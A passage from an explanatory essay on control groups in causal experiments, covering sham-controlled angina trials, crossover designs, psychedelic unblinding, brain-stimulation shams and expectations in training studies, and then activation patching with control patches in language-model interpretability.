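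The 11.8 seconds gained by the sham group do not measure the placebo effect alone. According to *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials*, improvement after placebo surgery includes every nonspecific influence. For instance, people tend to enter a trial when their symptoms are worse than usual, and many would have improved anyway. The sham lets the researcher subtract all these influences together, but to measure the effect of expectation itself she would need a third group that received no procedure. The same review reports mixed evidence on how much blinding matters. One analysis of 530 trials found that unblinded trials exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes, while another, of 138 trials, found no such difference.

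ORBITA did not rule out a benefit from PCI. In a secondary outcome, 49.5 per cent of the PCI group were completely free of angina at the end of the trial, against 31.5 per cent of the sham group. The American College of Cardiology considers the trial too small for a question of this importance, and the confidence interval for the effect on exercise time includes a gain of 40 seconds.

### Why the second trial gave a different answer

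The same research group then ran a second trial, ORBITA-2 (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023, *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*). This time the patients stopped their angina medicines. The researchers sedated them until they no longer responded to speech or touch, and assigned 151 to PCI and 150 to a sham. For 12 weeks the patients recorded their angina every day on a phone. The main outcome, a score that rose with the number of attacks and the amount of medicine patients had to restart, ended at 2.9 after PCI and 5.6 after the sham. About 40 per cent of the PCI group were free of angina, against 15 per cent of the sham group.

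Rajkumar and colleagues also checked whether patients could tell which procedure they had received. Their blinding index was roughly the share of a group who guessed correctly minus the share who guessed wrongly, so random guessing would give about 0. Before the patients went home, the index was 0.01 in the PCI group and −0.09 in the sham group. By 12 weeks it had risen to 0.19 and 0.24 respectively, which means that about 60 per cent were right if everyone guessed.

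This rise could mean that information about who had a stent had leaked, in which case the similarity condition failed towards the end. But patients whose angina had disappeared could also have reasonably inferred that they had a stent, in which case their guesses were a result of the treatment working. The second explanation seems more likely, because the staff who looked after the patients were still guessing at random after 12 weeks, and the benefit appeared immediately, when the patients were guessing at random too.

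The two trials differed in many ways:

| | ORBITA | ORBITA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 200 | 301 |
| Medicines for angina at the time of the procedure | Median of 3 | Few or none |
| Objective evidence of poor blood supply required | No | Yes |
| Arteries affected | One | One in most patients, up to three in others |
| Follow-up | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Main outcome | Treadmill time | Daily symptom score |
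| Contrast in treadmill time (95% interval) | 16.6 s (−8.9 to 42.0) | 59.5 s (16.0 to 103.0) |

The trials' disagreement is uncertain on the one outcome that both measured in seconds. The two contrasts differ by 43 seconds, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference, which combines the uncertainty in both, runs from about −8 to 93 seconds, so chance could account for much of it. The treadmill data in ORBITA-2 are also incomplete, covering only 235 patients, partly because hospitals suspended research visits during the pandemic.

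Rajkumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to medicines. *Achieving Optimal Medical Therapy*, a study of the drugs ORBITA's patients took, reports that 97.5 per cent of them were taking at least two angina medicines when the researchers assigned them to a group. If those medicines had already relieved most of the pain that a stent could relieve, the contrast would be small even though a stent alone would have worked well. This is an interaction like the one between the compound and expectation.

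Chiu and Dahabreh (2026), in *Comparing randomized trials*, offer a way to state the problem exactly. Let Y^{s,a} be the outcome a patient would have under the whole routine of trial s, including its monitoring and extra treatments, with a = 1 for the treatment under test and a = 0 for the control. Each trial estimates

E[Y^{s,1} − Y^{s,0} | S = s],

the average effect under its own routine in its own patients. But there are four such quantities, because we could also ask what each routine would have done in the other trial's patients. Suppose ORBITA's patients had gone through ORBITA-2's routine. If their contrast had been about 60 seconds, the routine would explain the difference between the trials, and if it had been about 17 seconds, the patients would.

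Chiu and Dahabreh show that two trials can disagree even after researchers adjust for differences between their patients. For the results to agree, the trials' routines must also meet one of three conditions: they have no effect of their own, they have the same effect in both trials, or they add the same amount to the outcomes of the treated and control groups. A programme of strong heart medicines probably meets none of these conditions.

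The choice of patients also seems to have mattered. In ORBITA, PCI relieved angina more than the sham did among patients whose stress scans had shown signs of poor blood supply to the heart, but only ORBITA-2 required such signs for entry, according to Medscape's *Angioplasty Finally Proven Beneficial in Stable Angina* (2023). *Symptoms, coronary artery disease and percutaneous coronary intervention* (Chotai, Chiew and Al-Lamee, 2025) reports that ORBITA-2 patients with typical angina had almost twice the odds of being symptom-free after PCI as patients with atypical symptoms.

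A newer trial does not separate these explanations. *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Chronic Total Occlusion Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2026) assigned 50 people with one completely blocked artery to PCI or a sham, and PCI gave about 31 more days without angina over six months than the sham did. These patients had stopped their medicines, but they had also been chosen because their pain came from that one artery. Comparing one of these trials with another is a ham-fisted way to learn what the medicines do, because so much else differs between them. Assigning the medicines at random within a single trial would be a better test. The medicines are a plausible explanation, and ORBITA's result stands for the patients it studied, who were already taking several of them.

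### Testing the same person more than once

A person tested twice has the same age, arteries and temperament both times, whereas two separate groups are alike only on average, so an experiment that compares each person with herself can need far fewer participants. Suppose that relief varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 4 units, and from day to day within one person with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of a single measurement across people is then 4² + 1² = 17, but comparing each person with herself removes the variation between people and leaves a variance of 1. To reach the same precision, a trial with separate groups would need 17 times as many people in each group, or 34 times as many in total.

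The cost is carry-over, in which the effect of one intervention lasts into the next test. Suppose the side effects are perfectly matched, the active pill gives a units of relief, and λ units of that relief remain on the second day. Let π₁ and π₂ stand for whatever else is different about the two days. The contrast between the active and inert pills is then

a − λ + (π₁ − π₂) for people who take the active pill first, and
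a − (π₁ − π₂) for people who take the inert pill first.

If half the people follow each order, the difference between the days cancels and the average contrast is a − λ/2. So randomising the order does not remove carry-over. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the researcher would report 1.5 rather than 2. She has controlled too much, because some of the cause was still present in some of her control tests.

Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Collateral Circulation in Stable Angina*, tested how much pain a blocked artery causes in individual patients. They inflated a small balloon in the narrowed artery of 51 patients for 60 seconds, which stopped the blood flow, and asked them to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Each patient had four real inflations and four fake ones, paired in random order. For the fake ones, the operator left the deflated balloon outside the narrowed stretch and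 inflated a decoy outside the patient's body to make the same sound. Subtracting a patient's average rating for the fake inflations from their average for the real ones gave an estimate of the pain caused by the blockage.

To limit carry-over, the researchers waited at least 30 seconds between tests, waited longer if pain or an abnormal heart trace persisted, and checked that blood flow had returned to normal. They also looked for a longer-lasting change, since a heart that has just been short of blood may tolerate the next shortage better. They found little sign of this, as pain stayed about the same from the first real inflation to the last.

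Because the researchers had a contrast for every patient, they could study why blocking an artery hurt some people more than others. A trial like ORBITA can do this only by comparing subgroups. Patients with better natural bypass vessels around the narrowing tended to feel less pain. Chotai and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, patients whose usual symptoms closely matched the pain from the balloon were more likely to get relief from PCI.

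PCI itself could not be tested this way, because a doctor can deflate a balloon in a minute but cannot remove a stent and restore the narrowing for a second test.

### Drugs that people can recognise

Patients cannot feel a stent, but a strong dose of psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, changes how people see and think for several hours. An inert pill does not, so participants can work out from these effects which one they took. Researchers call this functional unblinding. It threatens the similarity condition because people who know they received a promising new treatment have more reason to hope than people who know they did not.

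*Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* (2026) reports a review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials. Fewer than a third had checked whether blinding worked, and participants and investigators often guessed correctly which treatment had been given. *Psilocybin in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* describes a psilocybin trial by Sloshower in which 79 per cent of the placebo group knew after the first session that they had received the placebo. If the others all guessed wrongly, the group's blinding index was 0.58, compared with −0.09 for the sham group in ORBITA-2 before they went home.

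An active placebo is a control drug that produces noticeable effects but is not supposed to treat the condition. It helps when the real drug causes something common, such as a dry mouth, but it has helped less with psychedelics. *Effectiveness of ketamine-assisted psychotherapy as a treatment for treatment-resistant depression*, citing work by Bogenschutz and colleagues, reports that over 90 per cent of participants can identify their group even with an active placebo. *Psychedelic assisted psychotherapy (2020–2025)*, a 2026 review, concludes that no comparison drug fully reproduces the effects of a psychedelic. A drug that came closer might also relieve depression in the same way, and then the researcher would subtract part of the effect she was looking for.

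How much this matters depends on how hope enters the causal graph. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* (2026) considers an imaginary trial of psilocybin for depression with methylphenidate, a stimulant, as the active placebo. It separates the hopes people bring to the trial, which random assignment balances, from the expectations they form after taking the drug. These expectations may depend on which drug people think they took and on the psychedelic experience itself. If the experience gives someone a new sense that her life could improve, the drug has made her more hopeful, and her hope looks like a mediator. But if she is hopeful only because she knows she was not in the control group, the design of the trial has affected her.

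Suppose, for illustration, that depressed people improve by 4 points over six months without any special treatment. Psilocybin adds 2 points through its action on the brain, knowing that one has received it adds 3, and realising that one has missed out takes away 2. The treated group improves by 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 points and the control group by 4 − 2 = 2, so the contrast between them is 7, although the drug's own contribution is 2. A doctor who offered the drug openly should expect patients to improve by 5 points more than with ordinary care, since they would also know what they were taking. Neither the 2 nor the 5 includes the control group's disappointment, which adds 2 points to the contrast. Therapists and the assessors who rate the symptoms may also guess who received what, and their behaviour can add to the error.

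One way to reduce this problem is to make it harder for participants to infer from what they feel which treatment they received. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, researchers told healthy volunteers that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, including niacin, ibuprofen and a sedative. Six people in each group of eight received psilocybin and two received a placebo. Someone who felt slightly strange could attribute the feeling to several of the drugs. But these researchers were looking for a dose too small to notice. Volunteers who took enough to hallucinate would be unlikely to attribute the effect to ibuprofen, and small doses avoid the problem only by changing the putative cause much less.

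Another approach is to let everybody know what they are taking. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* describes an analysis that compared psychedelic trials with trials in which patients knowingly took ordinary antidepressants, and found no statistically significant difference in how depressed the patients were afterwards. Patients' hopes are probably closer to equal in this comparison than in a placebo trial. But nobody assigned patients at random between the two sets of trials, so they may have differed in how ill they were or how much therapy they received. The analysis therefore meets the similarity condition better than a placebo trial does, but meets the subject condition less well. It also tests whether psychedelics work better than antidepressants, and both could work even if there were no difference between them.

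### Clicks and twitches in brain stimulation

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a researcher holds a coil against someone's head and sends a brief pulse of current through it. The changing magnetic field induces a current in the part of the brain underneath. If people then do worse at a task, it may be because that part of the brain contributes to the task, but the pulse could also have distracted them, since each one makes a loud click, taps the scalp, and may make facial muscles twitch.

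The simplest control is to tilt the coil away from the head. The click remains, but most of the feeling on the scalp disappears, so the comparison doesn't fully control for that feeling. If the coil is not tilted far enough, some of the field also still reaches the brain, so the control includes part of the intervention being tested. Purpose-built sham coils work better. They contain a shield that weakens the field, and some have electrodes that give the scalp a mild shock in time with the click. People who have felt real stimulation may still notice the difference.

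The other common control is real stimulation somewhere else, often at the top of the head. This produces a real click and tap, but the sensation depends on the site. A pulse over the temple can make the jaw twitch, while one at the top of the head usually does not. The control site must also play no part in the task, or comparing against it will hide some of the effect.

A second task can help separate the effect of discomfort from the effect on the brain. Suppose that stimulating the test site instead of the control site slows people by 40 milliseconds on the task of interest, and by 15 milliseconds on another task in which neither site is thought to play a part. If the extra discomfort slows both tasks equally, it accounts for 15 of the 40 milliseconds, and the effect on the brain region accounts for the other 25. The two kinds of stimulation no longer need to feel the same, but the second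 task must be as easy to disrupt as the first.

### Expectations in training studies

People in a training study always know what they are practising. A psychologist testing whether fast action games sharpen attention can hardly hide from players which game they have been given. She usually has the control group play a slower game for the same number of hours, which matches the groups on time, equipment and contact with staff.

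The psychologists Walter Boot and Daniel Simons and their colleagues argued in 2013 that such a control is not enough, because the groups may still expect different things. Without training anyone, they showed people a short video of an action game or a slower one, described the tests that training studies use, and asked whether playing the game would improve scores on each. People who had seen the action game were more likely to expect improvement on tests of quick visual attention, where training studies had reported gains. Those who had seen Tetris, in which players rotate falling blocks, expected more improvement in mentally rotating shapes.

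A control game can raise the same expectations as the training for one outcome but not for another, so it may be a good control for only part of a study. Asking people only whether they expect the training to "help" would miss this. Boot and colleagues recommend measuring expectations for each test, and choosing control activities or tests for which both groups have the same expectations.

Their survey shows that the similarity condition fails, but not how large the error is, since people might expect to become faster without that expectation making them faster. Someone who wants to do well may concentrate harder on a dull test, but wanting to do well probably has less influence on the finest detail she can see. To find out how much expectation matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the training the same, which is a separate experiment that needs its own control.

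### Interventions on thoughts and feelings

In a training study, the researcher at least knows exactly what she changed, because the supposed cause is hours of play. But psychologists often want to know the effect of a mental state, such as whether sadness makes people more cautious. The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020) that interventions on such states are likely to be fat-handed, and that it is hard to find out how fat-handed they were.

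Suppose a researcher makes people sad by having them write about a loss. Some will also become angry, tired or preoccupied, and any of these could affect how cautiously they choose. A control group that writes about an ordinary day controls for the effects of writing and remembering, but not for anger. She could ask everyone how angry they are, but their answers depend on how they understand the question and how willing they are to admit to anger. No instrument can measure anger independently of what people report or do, as a blood test can measure a drug. Also, if half the people become angrier and half become less angry, the group's average can stay the same even though the intervention affected everyone's anger.

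Woodward's account does not conflict with this. He defines what it means for sadness to cause caution, whereas Eronen argues about how researchers can find psychological causes and leaves open whether there are any. Woodward thinks it plausible that many ordinary voluntary actions meet his conditions, but he presents this as an empirical claim, which could be true of pressing a switch and false of writing about a loss. The difficulty Eronen describes is greater if researchers want to know whether sadness acts directly, because they must then hold other variables fixed, and some of those will also be mental states.

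The philosopher John Campbell worries instead that a perfectly surgical intervention on someone's mind would be the wrong test. It would cut an intention off from its earlier causes, which include the person's own reasons. Someone whose intentions came from outside, whatever she believed or wanted, would no longer be acting as a rational agent, and we might learn little from her behaviour about how intentions normally work. We usually change people's minds by giving them reasons. Campbell proposes that we look for variables that work like a radio's volume dial, whose different settings go with large, specific and systematic differences in the outcome.

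Campbell worries about Woodward's demand for complete control, which is the easiest of his conditions to relax. Telling a randomly chosen half of a group that rain is forecast is a soft intervention on their beliefs about the weather. It leaves their other reasons for those beliefs in place, and the researcher can still learn whether believing it will rain makes people carry umbrellas. Eronen's objection still applies, because the forecast may also make people gloomy or cause them to cancel a walk. A control message that was equally gloomy but unrelated to rain would account for the gloom. The cancelled walk is a mediator, because it results from the belief itself, so the researcher should not control for it.

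Eronen is right that such a researcher can seldom check all the side effects, but the researcher does not need to measure the ones that the control also produces. A control is more likely to isolate the effect of a specific belief, which a single sentence can change, than the effect of a mood, which tends to alter many thoughts at once. Several controls with different faults would help here, as they did in the brain-scanner study of pain.

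### Treatments that transform people

The sociologist Kieran Healy and the philosopher L. A. Paul argue that some treatments change people so thoroughly that the treated group may no longer match the control group. This problem would remain even if the intervention were perfectly surgical. In *Transformative treatments*, Gelman quotes their claim that such a treatment "breaks the inferential structure of the experimental design".

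In one of Healy and Paul's examples, researchers let vampires bite a randomly chosen group of people. Afterwards, this group thinks much more highly of vampires than the control group does. But the people who were bitten have become vampires, so it is unclear what the experiment has revealed. Perhaps they always had preferences that being a vampire satisfies, and discovered this after they were bitten. Or perhaps the bite replaced their old preferences with new ones. The difference between the groups would be the same either way. Healy and Paul's less fanciful example is economists, since studying economics might also either bring out people's existing preferences or change them.

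A reader who commented on Gelman's post objected that the control group has to show what the treated group would have been like without the treatment, which random assignment still ensures on average, and doesn't have to resemble the treated group afterwards. This seems right, because if the subject condition required the groups to remain alike after the treatment, every treatment that worked would violate it. The condition is about what people are like when the researcher assigns them, or how they would have developed if she had treated them alike. Goodman-Wilson's wording, that the test and control subjects have the same causal and functional structure, needs to be read this way. If a bite changes someone's preferences and those preferences change what she says about vampires, the new preferences are a mediator, and their influence belongs in the total effect.

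In her reply in the discussion, Paul makes the more modest claim that the evidence does not settle which causal mechanism produced the result. That is true, and it is the usual difficulty of identifying the mechanism behind a total effect. The difficulty is greater here than for inflammation, which a blood test can track. The researcher could ask people about their preferences before the bite, but if the first explanation is right, they would not yet have known they had those preferences.

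Transformation causes more trouble for experiments that test the same person repeatedly. Nobody can turn a vampire back for the control test, so the carry-over is complete and permanent. Smaller changes could build up in the same way. Another commenter suggested that each survey question might slightly alter how people think, so that by the tenth question a respondent is not quite the same person as at the start.

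An intervention can also affect the measurement of the outcome. Suppose that new parents and people without children both rate their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10. If becoming a parent changes what somebody wants from life, the two ratings may not mean the same thing, and the zero difference between the groups would be hard to interpret. It matters to someone deciding whether to have a child whether parents are satisfied by the standards they had before or only by standards they acquired later, and she cannot learn this from the ratings alone.

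## Activation patching as a controlled intervention

A neural network is in some ways easier to experiment on than a person. A researcher can run the same network on the same input repeatedly, with no carry-over between runs, and she can set any number inside it to an exact value. Activation patching uses both advantages. She copies some of the numbers the network computes while processing one text, substitutes them for the corresponding numbers while it processes another, and measures how the output changes. She does this to find out which internal states the output depends on and what information they carry. She still needs a control intervention, because the numbers she replaces nearly always carry more than one piece of information.

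### Layers and activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues explain in *PatchLens* (2026), the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

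Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a component that processes each token's vector separately. In the text "The Colosseum is in", "Colosseum" can therefore influence the vector at "in", but "in" cannot influence the vectors before it. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token.

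Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a set of structural equations:

H₁ = f₁(X)
H₂ = f₂(H₁)
Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. Unlike the equations for the pill, these have no error terms, because the input determines every later value. The researcher can also carry out Pearl's do-operator literally by replacing the network's computation of H₁ with her own numbers and letting the remaining layers run unchanged.

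The researcher could instead study the activations without changing them, commonly by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the text from an activation. But a probe may pick up information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Somebody with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents it. To find out whether the information affects the output, the researcher has to change that information in the activation.

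### Patching step by step

Suppose she wants to know where a network holds the information that the Colosseum is in Rome. Her base prompt, the text whose run she will alter, is "The Colosseum is in". Her source prompt, which supplies the replacement, is "The Eiffel Tower is in". She then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the source prompt and save its activations. This is the source run.
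2. Run it on the base prompt and record the output. This is the base run.
3. Choose an activation to replace, such as the one at the last token of the landmark's name in a middle layer.
4. Run the base prompt again, but put the saved activation from the source run in that place. The later layers then compute as usual from the new numbers.
5. Compare the output of this patched run with that of the base run.
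6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other layers and tokens.

For the comparison she needs a single number. A common choice is the logit difference, which here is

D = (logit of "Paris") − (logit of "Rome").

D is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the cities are equally likely when D = 0. Subtracting one logit from the other removes anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount, such as a change in how strongly the network favours naming a city at all. But a patch could make "London" the most likely answer without changing D, so the other logits are worth checking too.

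The numbers in this example are invented. Let D be −2 in the base run, which makes "Rome" about seven times as likely as "Paris", and 4 in the source run, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome". In the patched run, D is 2.5. The recovery score expresses this as a fraction of the distance between the two ordinary runs:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

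A score of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved D to its value in the source run. Dividing by the distance lets the researcher average over prompt pairs with different starting points, although the score becomes unstable if the source and base runs give nearly the same D.

A patch can raise the recovery without bringing in any information about Paris. If a patch only destroyed the information about Rome and made the two logits equal, D would be 0 and the recovery would be (0 + 2)/6, or one third. A recovery of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the activation holds 75% of the information about Paris.

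### Adding a control patch

The patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt changed the city from Rome to Paris, but it also replaced information about the Colosseum with information about a different landmark, which conflicts with the word "Colosseum" elsewhere in the prompt. These are side effects if the putative cause is the city. As a control, the researcher can patch the same place with an activation from "The Trevi Fountain is in". This also changes the landmark but keeps the city the same, because the Trevi Fountain is in Rome.

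Suppose D is now −0.5. The recovery is (−0.5 + 2)/6 = 0.25, so just swapping one landmark for another accounts for a third of the original effect. The difference between the two patches' recoveries is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, which is the part she can attribute to the city.

The subject condition holds exactly because both patches act on the same network processing the same base prompt, and every number that neither patch affects is identical in the two runs.

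The similarity condition holds less exactly. Both patches overwrite the same activation with one that the network computed for a sentence of the same form, and both replace the Colosseum with another landmark. But a fountain may differ from an amphitheatre in ways that a tower does not, and one of the names may have appeared far more often in the training data. She can reduce this problem by repeating the comparison with many landmarks in each city. By Asiaee's simplest formula, 738 prompt pairs are enough to estimate an average recovery to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, if she fixes the number in advance and counts scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1.

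The control-difference condition holds if the Trevi activation carries "Rome" as the Colosseum activation did. She can check that the network completes "The Trevi Fountain is in" with "Rome". If it answered "Paris" instead, the control would introduce the cause it was meant to leave out.

Other source prompts make worse controls for this question:

| Source of the patch | City | D after the patch | Recovery | Contrast with the Eiffel Tower patch |
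|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | 2.5 | 0.75 | – |
| The Trevi Fountain is in | Rome | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The Colosseum is in | Rome | −2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The Louvre is in | Paris | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Copying the Colosseum activation back into its own run changes nothing. As a control, this is like giving patients no pill. It has none of the test patch's side effects, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly attribute the whole 0.75 to the city. It is still a useful check on the software, because any change in D would mean that the software was doing something other than copying numbers.

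The Louvre patch controls for too much. Because the Louvre is also in Paris, the patch changes the city just as the Eiffel Tower patch does, and the subtraction removes most of the effect she wanted to measure. The same patch would be a good control if she wanted to know whether anything about the Eiffel Tower matters besides its city. The contrast of 0.05 would then suggest that little else does.

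The contrast of 0.50 measures the effect of changing the city when the disturbance that both patches cause is also present. The later layers are nonlinear, so changing the city without that disturbance might have a different effect, just as the compound's effect depended on expectation.

### Changing an activation and changing a concept

A patch is a surgical intervention on the activation. It completely controls the activation, affects the output only through it, and leaves every number that does not depend on it as it was in the base run. But the researcher is interested in the city, and the network has no separate variable labelled "city".

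Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry many pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Patching an activation changes every piece of information in it that differs between the source and base prompts. A patch can therefore be a surgical intervention on the activation but a ham-fisted one on the concept, just as making everyone take the pill was a surgical intervention on taking the pill but not on the compound.

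Moving the landmark from Rome to Paris also moves it from Italy to France, which is hard to call a side effect. The network may favour "Paris" only because it is the most familiar French city. The Trevi Fountain patch cannot rule this out, because it leaves both the city and the country unchanged. A patch from a prompt about a landmark in Marseille would change the country to France without changing the city to Paris. If it raised D as much as the Eiffel Tower patch did, the researcher should attribute the effect to the country.

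The patch may also fail to take complete control of the concept. Attention heads before the middle layer may have copied information about Rome from "Colosseum" to the vectors at "is" and "in". The patched run would then contain information about both cities, making the patch a soft intervention on the concept. This could explain why the recovery is 0.75 rather than 1. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, she could get a recovery of exactly 1 by replacing the activations at every token of the layer, because the later layers depend on nothing else. But that would only reproduce the source run, and she would not learn which activation carries the city.

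### Control patches in real experiments

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example where the control changed the conclusion. Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on adding and subtracting clock times. Setting the output of five attention heads to zero damaged the model's answers, and restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke could also read information about the task from the activations of the selected heads. These results suggested that the leading head might carry the instruction to add or subtract.

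To test this, Quirke copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The difference is −0.129, so there is no sign that the first patch transferred addition specifically. Quirke concludes that it moved a broad mixture of information about the prompt.

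The control gave a more encouraging result in Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026). The networks had to complete groups of three arbitrary words in which the last word repeated either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). Without examples, Google's Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1 per cent of the time. Wessel patched 16 of its 208 attention heads with activations from a prompt containing ten examples, which raised the figure to 56 per cent. A similar patch for the ABB rule raised it from 8 to 73 per cent.

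The ABA and ABB patches are good controls for each other. Both come from prompts with ten examples and the same two final words, and both go into the same base prompt, but they lead to different answers. The patch might still have carried the answer itself rather than the rule, so Wessel also took activations from prompts that followed the same rule with entirely different words. With one group of heads in Llama 3.1-8B, these patches produced 36 per cent accuracy on ABA, compared with 39 per cent when the words matched. They could not have carried the answer itself, because the two prompts had no words in common.

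Wessel also patched randomly chosen heads, which left accuracy below 1 per cent. This kind of control shows that it matters where the patch is applied, much as stimulating a different part of the scalp does. It is less useful for showing which information matters, because replacing the output of a head that plays no part in the task may disturb the model very little.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studies prompts that override a word's usual meaning. Patches from the matching item gave average recoveries near or above 1 in all five models tested. Control patches from a different item gave negative averages, so they moved the output away from the source run. Recording every negative score as 0 would have made the control patches seem to have no effect and understated the difference between them and the matching patches.

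A researcher can also keep the patch the same and change the prompt that receives it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests whether an activation carries a constraint that should affect a model's decision. The patch passes if it shifts the log-probability gap between the correct answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1 in a prompt where the constraint applies, but by no more than 1 in a prompt where the researchers have removed it. A patch that favoured one answer regardless of the constraint would fail, because it would shift the gap in both prompts.

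### Choosing the replacement

Besides patching in an activation from another prompt, researchers also replace activations with zeros, with an average over many prompts, or with the activation from a randomly chosen prompt, which they call resampling. These methods differ in how much of the original information they keep.

| Replacement | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the activation carried | Nothing in the activation |
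| Average over many prompts | Whatever distinguishes the base prompt from the others | Roughly what the prompts have in common, such as their language |
| Activation from a random prompt | Everything on which the two prompts differ | Whatever they happen to share |
| Activation from a matched prompt | The chosen difference and whatever comes with it | What the researcher made the same in both prompts |

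Replacing an activation with zeros shows whether the network's output depends on anything the activation carried. If D changes, the researcher cannot tell whether the city, the language or the grammar was responsible. Zeros are also not a neutral input to the later layers, which may rarely or never have received such a vector. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that an average is slightly better in this respect, since it keeps some of what is typical. But an average can also be unlike any single activation.

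A resampled activation at least comes from a real run, but if that run used an unrelated text, such as a soup recipe, the swap changes the subject, the grammar and perhaps the language along with the city. A matched prompt changes much less. An older method adds random noise to the vectors of the base prompt's tokens and then restores one activation to its normal value. This method doesn't need a second prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result depends heavily on the amount of noise, and that with slightly too little the network still gives the right answer.

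The choice of matched prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest three prompts to pair with the Colosseum prompt. An Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark, and "The Louvre is in" does the reverse. To study how the network selects which fact to give, the researcher can compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". Each comparison controls for whatever the two prompts share, including things the researcher has not thought of.

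Patching between similar prompts also hides the activations they share. Suppose a researcher patches between a prompt asking which country Angela Merkel leads and one asking the same about Joe Biden. She may find the activations that distinguish the two politicians, but she will not find those that cause the later layers to name a country, because these are the same in both runs. This is useful if she wants to isolate the politicians, but it does not show that nothing else affects the answer.

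*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies activation patching to multiple-choice questions, where a network has to find the right answer and then give the letter beside it. It uses two sets of prompts to test these steps separately. Patching between prompts whose correct answers differ in content tests where the network handles the answer itself, and patching between prompts with different correct letters tests where it handles the letter.

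### Patching in either direction

The Colosseum and Eiffel Tower prompts require the same kind of fact, so either could be the base. The choice matters more when only one prompt produces the behaviour under study. Researchers call the prompt that produces it the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. They can copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the behaviour, or from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether it breaks it.

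A patch that restores the behaviour shows that the activation was sufficient, given everything else in the corrupted run, while one that breaks it shows that the activation was necessary, given everything else in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple circuit to show why the two tests can give different results. Suppose the behaviour requires two components, A and B. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one restores the behaviour, and corrupting only one has no effect.

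Their imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows another difference. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce the answer. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize". Restoring only the head's output fails because the neuron also depends on "Peace". A researcher who ran only this kind of test would find the neuron but miss the head. Restoring the neuron works because its output already reflects all the earlier computation in the clean run, including the head's.

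The direction of the patch also affects what a control has to rule out. Many kinds of damage can break a behaviour, so a patch may break it without changing the information of interest. A useful control patches in an activation from another prompt where that information is the same. In the landmark example, patching the Colosseum run with the Trevi Fountain activation should leave "Rome" as the most likely answer. If it does not, the researcher cannot attribute a similar breakdown after the Eiffel Tower patch to the change of city. A patch is less likely to restore a specific answer by accident, but erasing Rome alone produced a recovery of one third, so part of a score can still come from damage.

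### What a patch tests

"City" has so far been the researcher's word for something that an activation carries. Causal abstraction is a theory of what would make such a description correct. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare the network with a simple algorithm stated in terms that people understand. For the landmarks, the algorithm could be:

landmark → city → answer.

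The researcher specifies which activations correspond to "city" and which of their values count as Rome or Paris. This rule works like the one that assigned shades to colours in the bird example. The algorithm is a good abstraction if changing the activation in the network has the same result as changing the city in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues call the basic test an interchange intervention, and propose treating "activation patch" as a synonym. The researcher replaces the base prompt's city with the source prompt's city in the algorithm, and does the same with the corresponding activation in the network. The researcher then checks whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

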